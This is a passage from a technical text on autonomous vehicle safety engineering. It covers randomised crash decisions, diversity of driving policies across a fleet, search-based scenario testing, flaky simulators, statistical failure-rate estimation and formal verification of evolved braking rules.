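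But road users are not assigned to groups at random. Motorcyclists usually ride alone and bus passengers rarely do, so the same kind of person could lose every time. The weighted lottery gives the motorcyclist a chance, but an average of 0.67 more lives are lost per dilemma. Whether that chance justifies the extra deaths is a moral question. The fairness argument is strongest when there is one person on each side and the risks are equal, because a draw then causes no extra deaths.

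Chance can also help identical cars coordinate. Suppose two cars meet at a narrow gap, and both follow the rule "wait two seconds, then go". They will both go at the same time. If each waits for a random time instead, one will usually go first. A shared convention or a radio message would work better. For example, in a head-on emergency, two cars can pass each other if both always steer to their own right, but if each picks a side by coin toss, they will choose conflicting sides half the time.

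When the car faces an adversary, the harm of each action depends on what the adversary expects. Suppose an attacker can secretly block one of two escape routes. If the car always swerves left, the attacker can block the left and succeed every time, but if the car chooses between the routes with equal probability, the attacker succeeds only half the time. Randomizing helps only if the attacker cannot predict each choice. If the car can see which route is blocked, it should take the other one.

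Rafiee worries about more ordinary exploitation. Pedestrians who know that a car will always protect them may become careless, and criminals could step into the road to stop it. Random choice would deter both groups only if the car sometimes hit people it could have avoided. Cameras and prosecution are less dangerous deterrents.

### Ten policies in one fleet

Another purpose of using different policies across a fleet is to prevent one software flaw from affecting every car. Suppose an operator has 1,000 cars and each policy has a 10% chance of containing a certain flaw. If every car runs the same policy, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 have the flaw.

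If the operator instead gives each of ten policies to 100 cars, and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one policy is flawed is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

The chance that all ten are flawed is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

| Cars with the flaw | One policy | Ten independent policies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 0% | 39% |
| 200 | 0% | 19% |
| 300 or more | 10% | 7% |

The average is 100 flawed cars in both cases. Variety makes it much more likely that at least some cars will be flawed, but much less likely that the whole fleet will be. This can be worthwhile if the operator notices the first crashes quickly and withdraws the faulty policy while the other cars keep running.

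The 10% may change, however, because each of the ten policies needs its own tests. If a flaw causes a crash in one run out of 100, a thousand test runs on one policy would almost certainly reveal it. If the operator divides those runs equally among ten policies, each gets 100, and the chance of missing the flaw in a policy that has it is 37%.

The calculation also depends heavily on the policies' flaws being independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a mistake in the common specification puts the flaw into all ten policies, and that otherwise each policy independently has about a 5.3% chance of having it. Each policy's overall chance of having the flaw is still 10%, but the chance that the whole fleet has it rises from one in ten billion to at least 5%.

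### Why separate programs fail together

Software engineers tried a similar idea long before driverless cars. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification. The programs run together, and the majority decides the output. Voting protects against errors only to the extent that the programs fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. According to the embedded-systems writer Ganssle, 27 programmers each wrote a program from the same requirements, and each program was run through a million automated tests. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in a million tests. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures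 were independent, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption for the problem they had studied.

A small number of fault types caused most of the shared failures, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). People with similar training or the same reference materials tend to misread a specification in the same way. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) adds that programmers often reason alike and choose similar designs.

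Programs with no errors in common can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two such driving policies each fail in 1% of scenes. If every scene is equally hard, both fail in 0.01% of them. But if all the failures occur in the hardest tenth of scenes, each policy fails in 10% of those, and both fail in 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%, of all scenes, which is ten times as often.

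Policies from separate evolutionary searches may share a simulator, fitness function, inputs and training scenarios, as well as a specification. If the simulator contains only dry roads, ten different programs may all brake too late in the rain. Policies written by one language model may also repeat the same patterns. Engineers who want policies to fail independently should therefore vary the simulator, inputs and search method, as well as the random starting point.

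Running two policies on the same scenarios can show whether their failures are related. If one fails in 20 out of 1,000 scenarios and the other in 30, we would expect an average of 0.6 joint failures if the failures were independent. Twelve joint failures would show a strong connection. Such tests can reveal dependence, but they can't establish independence at the level a life-critical system needs. Butler and Finelli reach this conclusion about separately written programs that must be extremely reliable in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* describes later work by Les Hatton, which found that using several versions can still improve reliability when their failures are correlated.

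Robotaxi fleets have had shared faults. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 robotaxis because the cars could hit gates, chains and similar barriers. California's 2026 freeway ban over construction zones also applied to Waymo's cars as a group. But when cars share a program, a single update can repair them all.

### Who needs to know what the car will do

Other road users need to predict the action itself. In the scene with the child, swerving has a total harm of 13, partly because the car has a 30% chance of hitting the van. If the van driver expects the swerve and makes room, that chance falls to 10% and the total falls to 7, well below the 12 for braking. In this example, predictability reduces the harm by 6, while the two manoeuvres originally differed by only 1, though people often have too little time to react like this.

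Rafiee and colleagues also want crash software to be predictable, but they mean that all cars should follow the same or similar principles. Cars that all decided by coin toss would meet that standard, but a motorcyclist with half a second to choose which side to pass on still couldn't predict which way a car would go.

Using different policies across a fleet causes a milder version of this problem, because two cars that look identical may react differently. MAP-Elites can make it worse if its grid features are visible behaviours, such as swerving. To protect against shared faults, engineers want programs that work differently inside but behave alike on the road. They could use sensor input type or program structure as grid features, and require every policy to make the same basic manoeuvre in the same emergency.

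Crash investigators can wait for an explanation, but it has to be complete. They must establish which policy was running and whether the car swerved because of the random draw, a sensor error or a bug. Without a record of the draw, a manufacturer could blame a software fault on chance.

Regulators need to know before approval what the car is able to do. This requires evidence about every policy in a ten-policy fleet, and about every action that a randomized policy can select. Engineers can override the random selection in the simulator and test each permitted action in every scenario, so they don't have to wait for rare actions to come up by chance.

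### Recording and limiting the draw

Computers usually produce random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence. Serval mentions this as a reason to doubt that software can be truly random, but it also lets investigators repeat the draw exactly.

Grinbaum values opacity, and gives the example of programs whose behaviour is undefined and unknown even to the programmer. Investigators could not reliably replay such a program. Bodenschatz and colleagues instead see traceability as an advantage that machines have over people, because those affected or an independent body can check the code and the random draw. Traceability is much better for a car that may kill someone, so the draw should be unpredictable beforehand but fully reproducible afterwards.

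The car should therefore record:

- the software version and the inputs the policy received
- the permitted actions, with the estimated harm and probability of each
- the seed, the position in the random sequence and the number drawn
- the action the policy chose and the commands the car carried out

Suppose the published rule is to brake if the random number is below 0.5 and swerve otherwise. The record shows 0.37, and the car braked. An investigator who enters the same seed and inputs should get 0.37 and the same command. If the program outputs a swerve command instead, either the record or the software is wrong.

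The seed has to stay secret before the trip, or an attacker could predict the draw. The manufacturer must also be unable to replace it after a crash. To prevent this, the car can send an independent body a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed before it sets off. After a crash, the manufacturer reveals the seed, and anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. If the independent body supplies part of the seed, the manufacturer also can't choose a convenient one in advance.

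Publishing the probabilities also makes it possible to check for bias across many accidents, which a single accident could not reveal. Suppose cars have drawn lots 20 times between a passenger and someone outside, with published odds of 50:50, and the passenger has won 18 times. A fair draw would favour the passenger at least that often in only about one in 5,000 such series.

If the car may draw only among actions whose expected harm is within d of the lowest, the random draw can add at most d to the expected harm. A limit of one percentage point would allow a draw between braking and swerving in the scene with the child, but not between killing five people and killing one.

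The car should also choose at random only once per emergency. If it tossed a fair coin every tenth of a second, the chance of getting the same result ten times in a row would be 1 in 512, so it would almost certainly switch between braking and swerving within a second. After the random choice, it should switch to another action only if that action becomes clearly safer.

Even with these measures, the motorcyclist and the van driver can't tell what the car is about to do. When two actions are equally harmful, a fixed rule such as "brake and stay in lane" does no more harm than a coin toss, and other people can learn to expect it. A lottery is worth using only if the gain in fairness outweighs the loss of predictability.

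## Finding failures with search-based testing

In search-based testing, engineers use evolution to find failures in a finished policy. They hold the policy fixed, evolve the traffic around it, and keep the scenarios that bring the car closest to a crash. This resembles the half of COvolve that wrote harder environments, except that the policy doesn't change in response.

The search needs each scenario as a list of values it can change. For the scene with the child, the list might hold the child's starting point and speed, the gaps to the motorcyclist and the van, and the road's friction. The score usually measures how close the car came to hitting someone, because a crash count would stay at zero until the first crash and couldn't guide the search before then. Suppose the car stops 2 metres short of a child who appears 20 metres ahead. A mutation that moves the child to 19 metres cuts the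 margin to 1 metre. The new scenario scores better, so the search uses it to produce more scenarios, and after a few generations the car hits the child in one of them.

There are too many possible scenarios to run them all. One map in the CARLA simulator has 372 points where a vehicle can start. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *From Particles to Perils* that with only five vehicles around the tested car, there are about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ possible starting arrangements.

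### A full example on Apollo

*SCENORITA* (Almanee, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested version 6.0 of Baidu's Apollo in scenarios that lasted up to 30 seconds and contained 1 to 70 other road users. Ten values described each road user: an identifier, start and end points, heading, speed, length, width, height, type (vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian) and whether it moved.

The search created new road users by combining and altering existing ones. Crossover swapped a run of values between two road users, so a cyclist might get a lorry's speed. If a resulting value broke a limit, such as 60 km/h for a pedestrian, the software replaced it with a random permitted one. Mutation changed single values. Occasionally the search copied the fittest road user from another scenario or deleted the least fit. NSGA-II, the multi-objective algorithm described earlier, chose the parents using five measures, one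 for each kind of violation.

Almanee and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. One was an older encoding, in which crossover moves whole road users between scenarios without altering them. The other generated road users at random within the same limits. They ran each method for 12 hours on each of three maps of Californian streets, and repeated everything five times. A scenario took about 64 seconds, so each run covered only about 13 generations of 50 scenarios. The table gives the average number of distinct violations across the three maps.

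| Violation | Limit | New encoding | Older encoding | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Distance of 0 m | 386 | 246 | 264 |
| Speeding | 8 km/h over the limit | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| Slow lane change | 5 s across the line | 291 | 275 | 269 |
| Fast acceleration | 4 m/s² | 132 | 109 | 109 |
| Hard braking | 4 m/s² | 196 | 183 | 166 |
| Total | | 1,026 | 831 | 826 |

The older encoding did no better than chance overall and found fewer collisions. A search therefore needs a random baseline to show whether evolution contributed anything.

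The new encoding helped most with collisions, probably because each road user has its own distance from the car, which selection can use to identify the one that caused the danger. The car's acceleration is the same number for every road user in the scenario, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

The set-up would need two changes to test emergencies. The hard-braking limit would penalise a car for braking at 8 metres per second squared to save the child, so it should apply only when hard braking is unnecessary. Apollo's built-in simulator also moved the car exactly as planned, without simulating control, so it could not reveal crashes caused by slow brakes or a lack of grip.

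### Learning where the failures lie

A list of failures does not show what causes them. In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) combined NSGA-II with decision trees, which split the scenarios into groups by simple conditions. They tested an industrial emergency braking system with one car and one pedestrian. Each scenario had nine values: rain or snow, fog, visibility, road shape, the car's speed, and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two position coordinates. A scenario counted as critical if the system detected the pedestrian with more than 50% certainty but the car still hit them at over 30 km/h.

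Every five generations, the software built a tree that grouped all the scenarios so far, and restarted the search inside the groups where most scenarios were critical. In one early tree, 21% of 1,200 scenarios were critical. Among the scenarios with a bend radius of 10 to 40 metres, a pedestrian moving at 7.2 km/h or more and a certain range of walking directions, 69% were critical.

Over 15 runs of 24 hours each, the guided search found 731 distinct critical scenarios, compared with 411 for NSGA-II alone. The critical groups shrank from an average of 17.2% of the space of possible scenarios to 3.5%.

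The trees also helped with debugging. Engineers had expected curved roads to be dangerous, because a pedestrian enters the camera's view late on a bend. When early results showed no such danger, the researchers traced this to a sensor output that had caused some collisions to be labelled as harmless. The engineers concluded that a wider camera view or a second camera might help.

### Recent searches and what they found

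Later tools mostly changed the encoding or the way the search moves. *EpiTESTER* (Lu, Ali and Yue, 2023) used a neural network to choose which values the search should leave unchanged, and tested Interfuser, a neural driving system. *PAFOT* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Neelofar and Aleti, 2024) divided the space around the car into a grid of nine squares and evolved instructions for which square two other vehicles should each enter and how fast. This kept the traffic close enough to affect the car, but *PAFOT* tested only CARLA's basic built-in driver.

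In *CORTEX-AVD*, Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) ran 36,000 CARLA simulations of two vehicles meeting at a junction. A genetic algorithm chose the scenarios for half of the simulations, and the other half used random sampling. The algorithm produced 3,249 collisions and random sampling produced 2,482. The gap widened over time, and in the last 10 of the 30 generations the algorithm produced 1,407 collisions and random sampling produced 803. Part of the gain came from the algorithm generating fewer scenarios that the simulator could not execute. Among the valid scenarios, 24% of those chosen by the algorithm and 19% of those sampled randomly ended in a collision.

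These collisions reveal little about any driving policy. Shimanuki and colleagues name no driving system, and their search could change the tested car's own speed, braking strength and safety distance. A search that can weaken the brakes will find crashes whatever policy the car uses. Engineers who want to test a policy should let the search change only what the policy does not control.

The particle-based method of Liang, Cheng and colleagues, called PtoP, gives clearer evidence because it tested named systems. Each "particle" is one road user's starting position and heading relative to the car. A small neural network learns from earlier runs to predict how dangerous a start will be, and the particles then move by

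new start = old start + step × (pull towards danger + push away from other particles)

The pull makes failures more likely, while the push stops the particles from all gathering around one kind of failure, as solutions tend to do in genetic algorithms. Once the simulation begins, a separate method steers the road users towards dangerous situations.

The table shows the percentage of runs in which Apollo 8.0 committed a violation. KING is an earlier method that adjusts other road users' paths using gradients, while MOSAT and GARL use genetic algorithms.

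| CARLA map | PtoP | KING | MOSAT | GARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small town | 23.1 | 21.0 | 19.4 | 18.1 |
| Motorway | 18.3 | 15.2 | 15.7 | 15.0 |
| Countryside | 30.1 | 26.1 | 24.0 | 24.6 |
| City | 19.8 | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.9 |

PtoP was best on every map, but the improvement of "up to 27.68%" in its abstract is relative, and the absolute difference is five percentage points (23.1% against 18.1%). The figures are averages of only four repetitions, and on two maps the lead over KING could be due to chance.

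The violations also included crossing a solid line, running a red light and standing still for 15 seconds when the route was clear. In one case, Apollo crossed a solid line to avoid a merging vehicle, which may have been the right decision.

With the same settings, Autoware, another open-source driving system, committed violations in 22% to 37% of runs. Liang, Cheng and colleagues suspect a known problem between Autoware and CARLA that can make the car fail to detect stationary or slow vehicles. Some of these failures may therefore have been caused by the test set-up rather than Autoware's driving.

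*From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) presents a two-stage search. The first stage looks for conflicts, which are hazardous encounters that are easier to find than near-collisions. The second stage takes the scenario with the most conflicts and mutates those encounters until they become crashes.

### Is the scenario realistic?

A search finds failures caused by an unrealistic simulation as readily as those caused by a weak policy. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used scenarios that combined bends with radii of 5 to 40 metres with car speeds of up to 90 km/h. At that speed, even a 40-metre bend requires a sideways acceleration of 15.6 metres per second squared, about twice what tyres usually provide. Their constraints tied the road's shape to the pedestrian's position but not to the car's speed, so some "critical" scenarios on bends may be impossible. Engineers can exclude such scenarios by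 checking each one against the friction limit before running it.

Limits can also be too strict, removing scenarios that are rare but possible. EpiTESTER allowed pedestrians to move only at walking speeds of 0.94 to 1.43 metres per second, which excludes a running child. Almanee and colleagues allowed up to 10.5 km/h, or 2.9 metres per second.

Other people's reactions are harder to judge. In one scenario that Almanee and colleagues describe, Apollo failed to predict that a truck would cross a junction, braked from 26 km/h and stopped in the middle. The truck hit it about a second later. Apollo's late reaction is a fault, but a truck driver might have braked and avoided the crash, so engineers should rerun such cases with a truck that reacts.

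People can also rate whether the traffic's movements look plausible. Thirty experienced drivers watched 12 of PtoP's videos, and the median rating for every video was neutral or better, though some drivers objected to vehicles that constantly changed lanes. However, drivers can't tell from a video how often the situation it shows occurs.

### Was the crash avoidable?

If no policy could have prevented a crash, it does not reveal a fault in this one. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) offers a quick check that covers the two seconds before impact. The collision counts as avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to one side, or a clear distance ahead greater than

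d = v² ÷ (2 × 6.5) + 1.5

where v is the car's speed in metres per second, 6.5 is the assumed braking and 1.5 is a margin in metres.

In the scene with the child, the car travels at 14 metres per second, so d is 16.6 metres. The child appears 13 metres ahead and the van blocks the next lane, so the crash counts as unavoidable. At 10 metres per second, d would be only 9.2 metres and the same crash would count as avoidable. The check therefore does not detect the mistake of driving too fast past parked cars, because that mistake happened before the child appeared. Engineers should also rerun the scenario from an earlier point with the car approaching more slowly.

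The formula can also be wrong in the other direction. On a wet road, with braking of 4.5 metres per second squared and a quarter-second delay, a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 13.6 metres to stop. It would hit the child even though the formula classes the crash as avoidable.

A stronger check is to run several other policies in the same scenario. The crash was avoidable if any of them avoids it. If none does, a better policy might still avoid it. Unavoidable crashes are still worth keeping, since a car that hits the child at 14 metres per second has failed badly if braking would have reduced the impact speed to 6.6.

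### Is it a new failure?

A search that finds one weakness tends to return to it hundreds of times. Almanee and colleagues grouped similar violations with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points that lie close together. They compared collisions by eight features at the moment of impact: the car's position, speed and heading, the side that was hit, and the other road user's type, size, speed and heading. This removed 25% of the violations that the new encoding had found.

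The car's position on the map is one of those features, so a single programming fault that causes crashes at two junctions counts twice. The 1,026 distinct violations may come from far fewer faults. Two faults can also produce crashes that look alike and be counted as one. The most reliable way to check whether failures share a cause is to repair the fault and rerun them all. Those that disappear together probably had the same cause.

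### Does it happen again?

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nobody has changed anything. Tests run in simulators can be flaky, even though simulators are supposed to be repeatable. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and processes running at the same time among the sources of variation.

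Measured rates of flaky tests vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which about a third of CARLA scenarios were potentially flaky. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2026) studied CARLA and another simulator, MetaDrive, and found that 43.6% of benchmark scenarios were flaky.

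These figures are hard to compare, partly because more reruns expose more flakiness. A scenario that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing ten runs in a row.

Search makes the problem worse because it selects accidental failures, just as evolution favours lucky policies. If each of 1,000 harmless scenarios has a 2% chance of failing by accident, about 20 will fail, and the search will keep them and breed new scenarios from them. Engineers should therefore rerun every failure and report how often it recurs. Ten reruns give only a rough estimate. If three fail, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

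Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, investigated whether machine learning could identify flaky tests with fewer reruns. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes running each test in two simulators and prioritizing tests that have the same outcome in both. This filters out many results caused by the quirks of one simulator, but it may also give low priority to a real failure that only one of them models properly, such as a skid on a wet road.

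A failure that does not recur when the test is rerun may still be real, because timing inside the car's own software can vary on the road too. Engineers can record everything the policy received during the failed run and replay it to the policy. If the policy gives the same commands, the variation came from outside the policy.

### From failures to failure rates

In the experiment by Shimanuki and colleagues, 14% of the randomly sampled runs ended in a collision, a far higher rate than in real traffic. The random runs covered ranges of speeds and distances that the researchers had chosen, without regard to how often each combination occurs in traffic, and the genetic algorithm then favoured the worst of them. The share of failures therefore depends on how strongly the search is directed towards failures, as well as on how bad the policy is. A search that finds no failures does not prove that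 the policy is safe, because a better search might find some.

To estimate a failure rate, engineers have to draw scenarios at random in proportion to how often they occur. If the policy fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the trials took place in a simulator, the bound applies only to driving in that simulator.

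*Testing Autonomous and Automated Driving Functions* (Wotawa, 2022) reports that the United States had 1.11 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2019. A car would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. The research institute RAND gives 275 million miles, which corresponds to a rate of 1.09. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

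The calculation also assumes that the policy stays the same. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, but an update that changes how the cars behave weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

### Importance sampling

Engineers can reduce the number of simulated trials by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Each run gets a weight

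w = f ÷ q

where f is how often the scenario occurs on the road and q is how often the engineers chose to test it. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose a child runs out on 1 in 10,000 trips, and a car driven by the policy hits the child in 10% of those cases and never crashes otherwise. The true rate is one crash per 100,000 trips. With ordinary sampling, engineers would need about 10 million simulated trips to estimate this rate with a standard error of 10% of its value, because that precision requires about 100 crashes.

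If they instead put the child into half of the runs, each run with the child gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. The car crashes in 5% of all runs, and multiplying 5% by 0.0002 gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000. About 1,900 runs give the same precision, roughly 5,000 times fewer than before.

The estimate is accurate only if f is. If f puts the rate of children running out at 1 in 10,000 trips but the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and adding more runs won't correct it. The engineers must also leave some chance of testing every scenario in which the policy could crash. If they never simulate a cyclist at night, the total leaves out those crashes, and the engineers can't tell this from the result.

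Engineers cannot use failures from an evolutionary search directly in this formula, because the search chose each scenario based on earlier results and the scenario's q is unknown. But the failures show where the dangerous situations are, so engineers can use them to decide which scenarios to test more often, then draw a fresh sample with known probabilities.

### How often to run a randomised policy

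A policy that draws lots needs several runs per scenario, because a single run shows only one of its possible actions.

| Chance of drawing the action | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

Testing an action takes more than one run if other things also vary. Suppose the policy swerves in 1% of runs and 20% of its swerves end in a crash. Such crashes occur in only 0.2% of ordinary runs, so engineers would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. If they force the policy to swerve every time, they need 14. They can then multiply the crash rate they observe by 1% to estimate the rate in ordinary runs, which is importance sampling applied to the policy's own choices.

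### Keeping the final test separate

Scenarios used to evolve a policy cannot serve as its final test, because selection inflates the policy's score on them. Wotawa likewise states that neural networks must be trained and evaluated on different examples.

Scenarios from search-based testing likewise lose their value as a final test once engineers have used them to repair the policy. If the policy hit a child in one scenario and engineers fixed that fault, they can rerun the scenario to check that the fault has not returned, but passing it is weak evidence that the policy will handle other scenes safely.

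Even with separate training and test files, a policy can be tested on scenarios it has practically seen, because a search produces many near-copies. For example, one set may have the child at 13 metres and the other at 13.2. Engineers should keep each group of similar scenarios in one set and reserve some maps and types of hazard entirely for the final test.

They also have to use that test sparingly. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a policy, each of which fails in 1% of scenarios, and gives each version its own 300-run test. Each version has a 5% chance of passing without a failure, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one will. If the team releases that version and applies the rule of three, it will report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, although its procedure leads to this false claim more often than not. The team should choose a version first, then test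 it once on scenarios that nobody has used. If that version fails and the team changes it, the next test needs new scenarios.

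## Reading, proving and monitoring an evolved policy

A policy that passes its final test can still fail in a scene that nobody simulated. Engineers can look for such failures by reading the program, and can sometimes rule them out with a mathematical proof. Once the car is on the road, a separate component called a runtime monitor can check each action the policy proposes and replace any that are unsafe.

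### Inspecting the program

Simplifying an evolved program makes it easier to read. Hein and colleagues did some of this during the search, when their software replaced any two constants being added with their sum. Błądek, Krawiec and Swan (2018), in *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*, simplified programs with Microsoft's solver Z3. A solver is software that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions, or proves that there are none. Engineers can also use one to check a simplification they made by hand, by asking for an input on which the original and simplified programs give different outputs. If none exists, the two are equivalent, which rerunning them could not prove.

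A solver can find dead code in a similar way, by showing that no possible input satisfies a branch's condition. Engineers can then delete the branch. They should not delete a branch just because it never ran in 10,000 simulations, since it may handle a rare situation, such as braking for a child at night.

The next step is to trace every branch to a written requirement, and every requirement to a branch. One of the offspring programs described earlier brakes fully when impact is less than two seconds away, and otherwise brakes at a hundredth of the closing speed. The full braking meets a requirement, but the gentle braking for an obstacle 300 metres away doesn't, so somebody has to justify or remove it. Tracing requirements to branches reveals omissions, such as a missing branch for a motorcyclist behind the car.

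The order of the branches matters too. Guo and colleagues print a simplified version of their evolved program for landing a spacecraft. At high altitude, this version fires the main engine if the craft is falling too fast, and checks the tilt only if it isn't. So a craft that is falling too fast while lying on its side would push itself sideways. Near the ground, the printed version doesn't correct tilt at all. The full program handles more cases, so these may not be real faults, but a reader can spot them in minutes and write a test for each.

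### Small errors in the readings

At 20 metres per second, the two-second program does nothing if the measured gap to a stationary obstacle is 40.1 metres and brakes fully if it is 39.9. A sensor error of 20 centimetres can therefore switch the brakes between off and full. If braking rose steadily from zero at 2.5 seconds to full force at 2.0, the same error would change the braking by at most 2% of full force.

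Errors in speed can be worse, because a negative closing speed also triggers full braking. If the car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 0.1 metres per second, a reading of −0.1 makes it brake fully and unnecessarily.

Engineers can measure a policy's sensitivity by shifting many recorded inputs by the sensor's known error and noting the largest change in the action. A solver can search for the worst case among all inputs, including unrecorded ones. Some jumps in the action are unavoidable, because a program that chooses between braking and swerving has to switch somewhere. Using different thresholds for starting and stopping an action at least keeps the program from switching back and forth.

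### Are short programs easier to predict?

Researchers usually measure readability by size. On the scale used by Hein and colleagues, a variable, a constant or a plus sign counts as 1, a division as 2, an "and" as 4 and an "if" as 5. They took these weights from a commercial program and suggested that experts could set their own. Guo and colleagues counted lines of code and measured how much it branched. They say such code can be formally verified, but they report no proof. Neither team tested whether people could predict what the programs would do.

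A short program can be hard to predict. The rule "brake fully if sin(50 × gap) > 0" is shorter than the two-second program, but its decision flips with every 6 centimetres of gap. The two-second program is easy to predict at any one moment, yet few readers would guess that it switches the brake on and off on a dry road. Short programs are probably easier to predict than long ones when both use the same simple operations. A better test than length would be to show engineers 20 scenes, some of them close to the program's thresholds, and ask them what the car will do in the next three seconds.

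### Proving a braking rule

Formal verification uses mathematics to check a requirement for every input in a stated range. Take the rule "brake fully when the gap is less than 2v", where the gap is in metres and v is the car's speed in metres per second. Suppose the car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. To stop for a stationary obstacle, it needs

0.5v + v² ÷ 12

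metres. The rule starts braking at a gap of 2v, so it is safe only if

2v ≥ 0.5v + v² ÷ 12

which simplifies to v ≤ 18. At 20 metres per second, the rule allows 40 metres, but the car needs 43.3 and hits the obstacle at 6.3 metres per second.

A solver can find this failure without a simulation. Engineers describe a violation of the requirement, in this case a car that is not yet braking but can no longer stop:

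0 ≤ v ≤ 40, gap ≥ 2v, gap < 0.5v + v² ÷ 12

The solver might return v = 20 and gap = 40, which is a counterexample. If the engineers lower the speed limit in the first condition to 18, no values satisfy all three conditions, which proves the rule for every speed up to 18 metres per second. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes the same approach in general terms, where the verifier checks that the opposite of the specification has no solution.

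The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If the program checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, the car may travel a further 0.1v before it responds, and the safe speed limit falls to 16.8 metres per second. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4.5 metres per second squared, the original limit falls to 13.5 metres per second. The rule also releases the brake whenever the gap rises above 2v again, so engineers have to prove that every release leaves enough room to stop.

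### Turning the counterexample into a test

The counterexample becomes a new scenario for the search, in which a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres from a stationary obstacle. The original rule fails this scenario. A mutant that brakes when the gap is less than 2.2v passes, because it would already have started braking at 44 metres. The solver then finds that the mutant fails at 25 metres per second, where it starts braking at 55 metres but needs 64.6. This failure becomes another test, and the cycle continues.

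The search could satisfy the solver up to 40 metres per second by raising the constant to 3.9. But at 10 metres per second, that rule would brake fully 39 metres from an obstacle, when 13.3 would be enough. A better rule would be

*brake fully when gap < 0.5v + v² ÷ 12 + 2*

which leaves a margin of 2 metres at any speed. The search has a reason to prefer this rule only if the specification also limits unnecessary braking.

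### What counterexamples add to the search

The 2017 conference paper *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming* (Krawiec, Błądek and Swan) tested this loop on 12 small programming tasks with whole numbers, including returning the larger of two numbers. In the example in the 2018 article of the same name, a candidate program for that task returned the smaller number, and the solver Z3 produced the counterexample −1 and 0. The search adds such inputs to its tests, uses the number of tests passed as the fitness score, and ends when the solver proves a program correct.

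The most successful version replaced tournaments with lexicase selection. To choose a parent, lexicase selection picks a test at random, discards every program that fails it, and repeats with other tests until one program is left. This could be useful for emergencies, because a program that is mediocre overall can still become a parent if it is the only one to pass a rare, difficult test.

With time limits of about 3 to 30 minutes, this version found a proven program in all 30 runs on 10 of the 12 tasks. With random tests instead of counterexamples, success rates on those ten tasks ranged from 0% to 97%. The advantage was much smaller when each method could evaluate the same number of programs, regardless of time. Much of the benefit therefore came from speed, because searches with counterexamples usually needed far fewer tests.

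The tasks were tiny compared with driving. No version solved a search task with five inputs, and none learned to add four numbers within the time limit. The scene with the child has four road users, each with a position and a speed, not counting road conditions.

Błądek and colleagues later found that sending a program to the solver once it passed about 75% of the tests worked best. A check took between 0.03 and 0.35 seconds on average, but occasionally as long as 30 seconds. They compared evolution with two exact methods that build programs directly from the specification. These solved every whole-number task in at most 1.5 seconds, far faster than evolution, but produced longer programs. On 13 text-processing tasks, the one exact method that could attempt them solved only two. Evolution is therefore most useful when exact methods fail or when people have to read the resulting program.

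*Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking* (2014) described a genetic programming system that used Z3 both to calculate fitness and to generate counterexamples. It predates the work of Błądek and colleagues, who believed their genetic programming system was the first to use counterexamples from formal verification.

### Evolving a controller with a proof

Those programs give one answer and stop, whereas a car keeps moving, so a proof about driving has to cover what happens over time. One way is to find a quantity that cannot cross a dangerous value. For a car braking at 6 metres per second squared towards a stationary obstacle, a suitable quantity is

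gap − v² ÷ 12

The gap shrinks by v metres per second, and v² ÷ 12 shrinks at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant. If the difference is positive when braking takes effect, it stays positive and the car stops before the obstacle. This calculation holds for every starting speed and distance.

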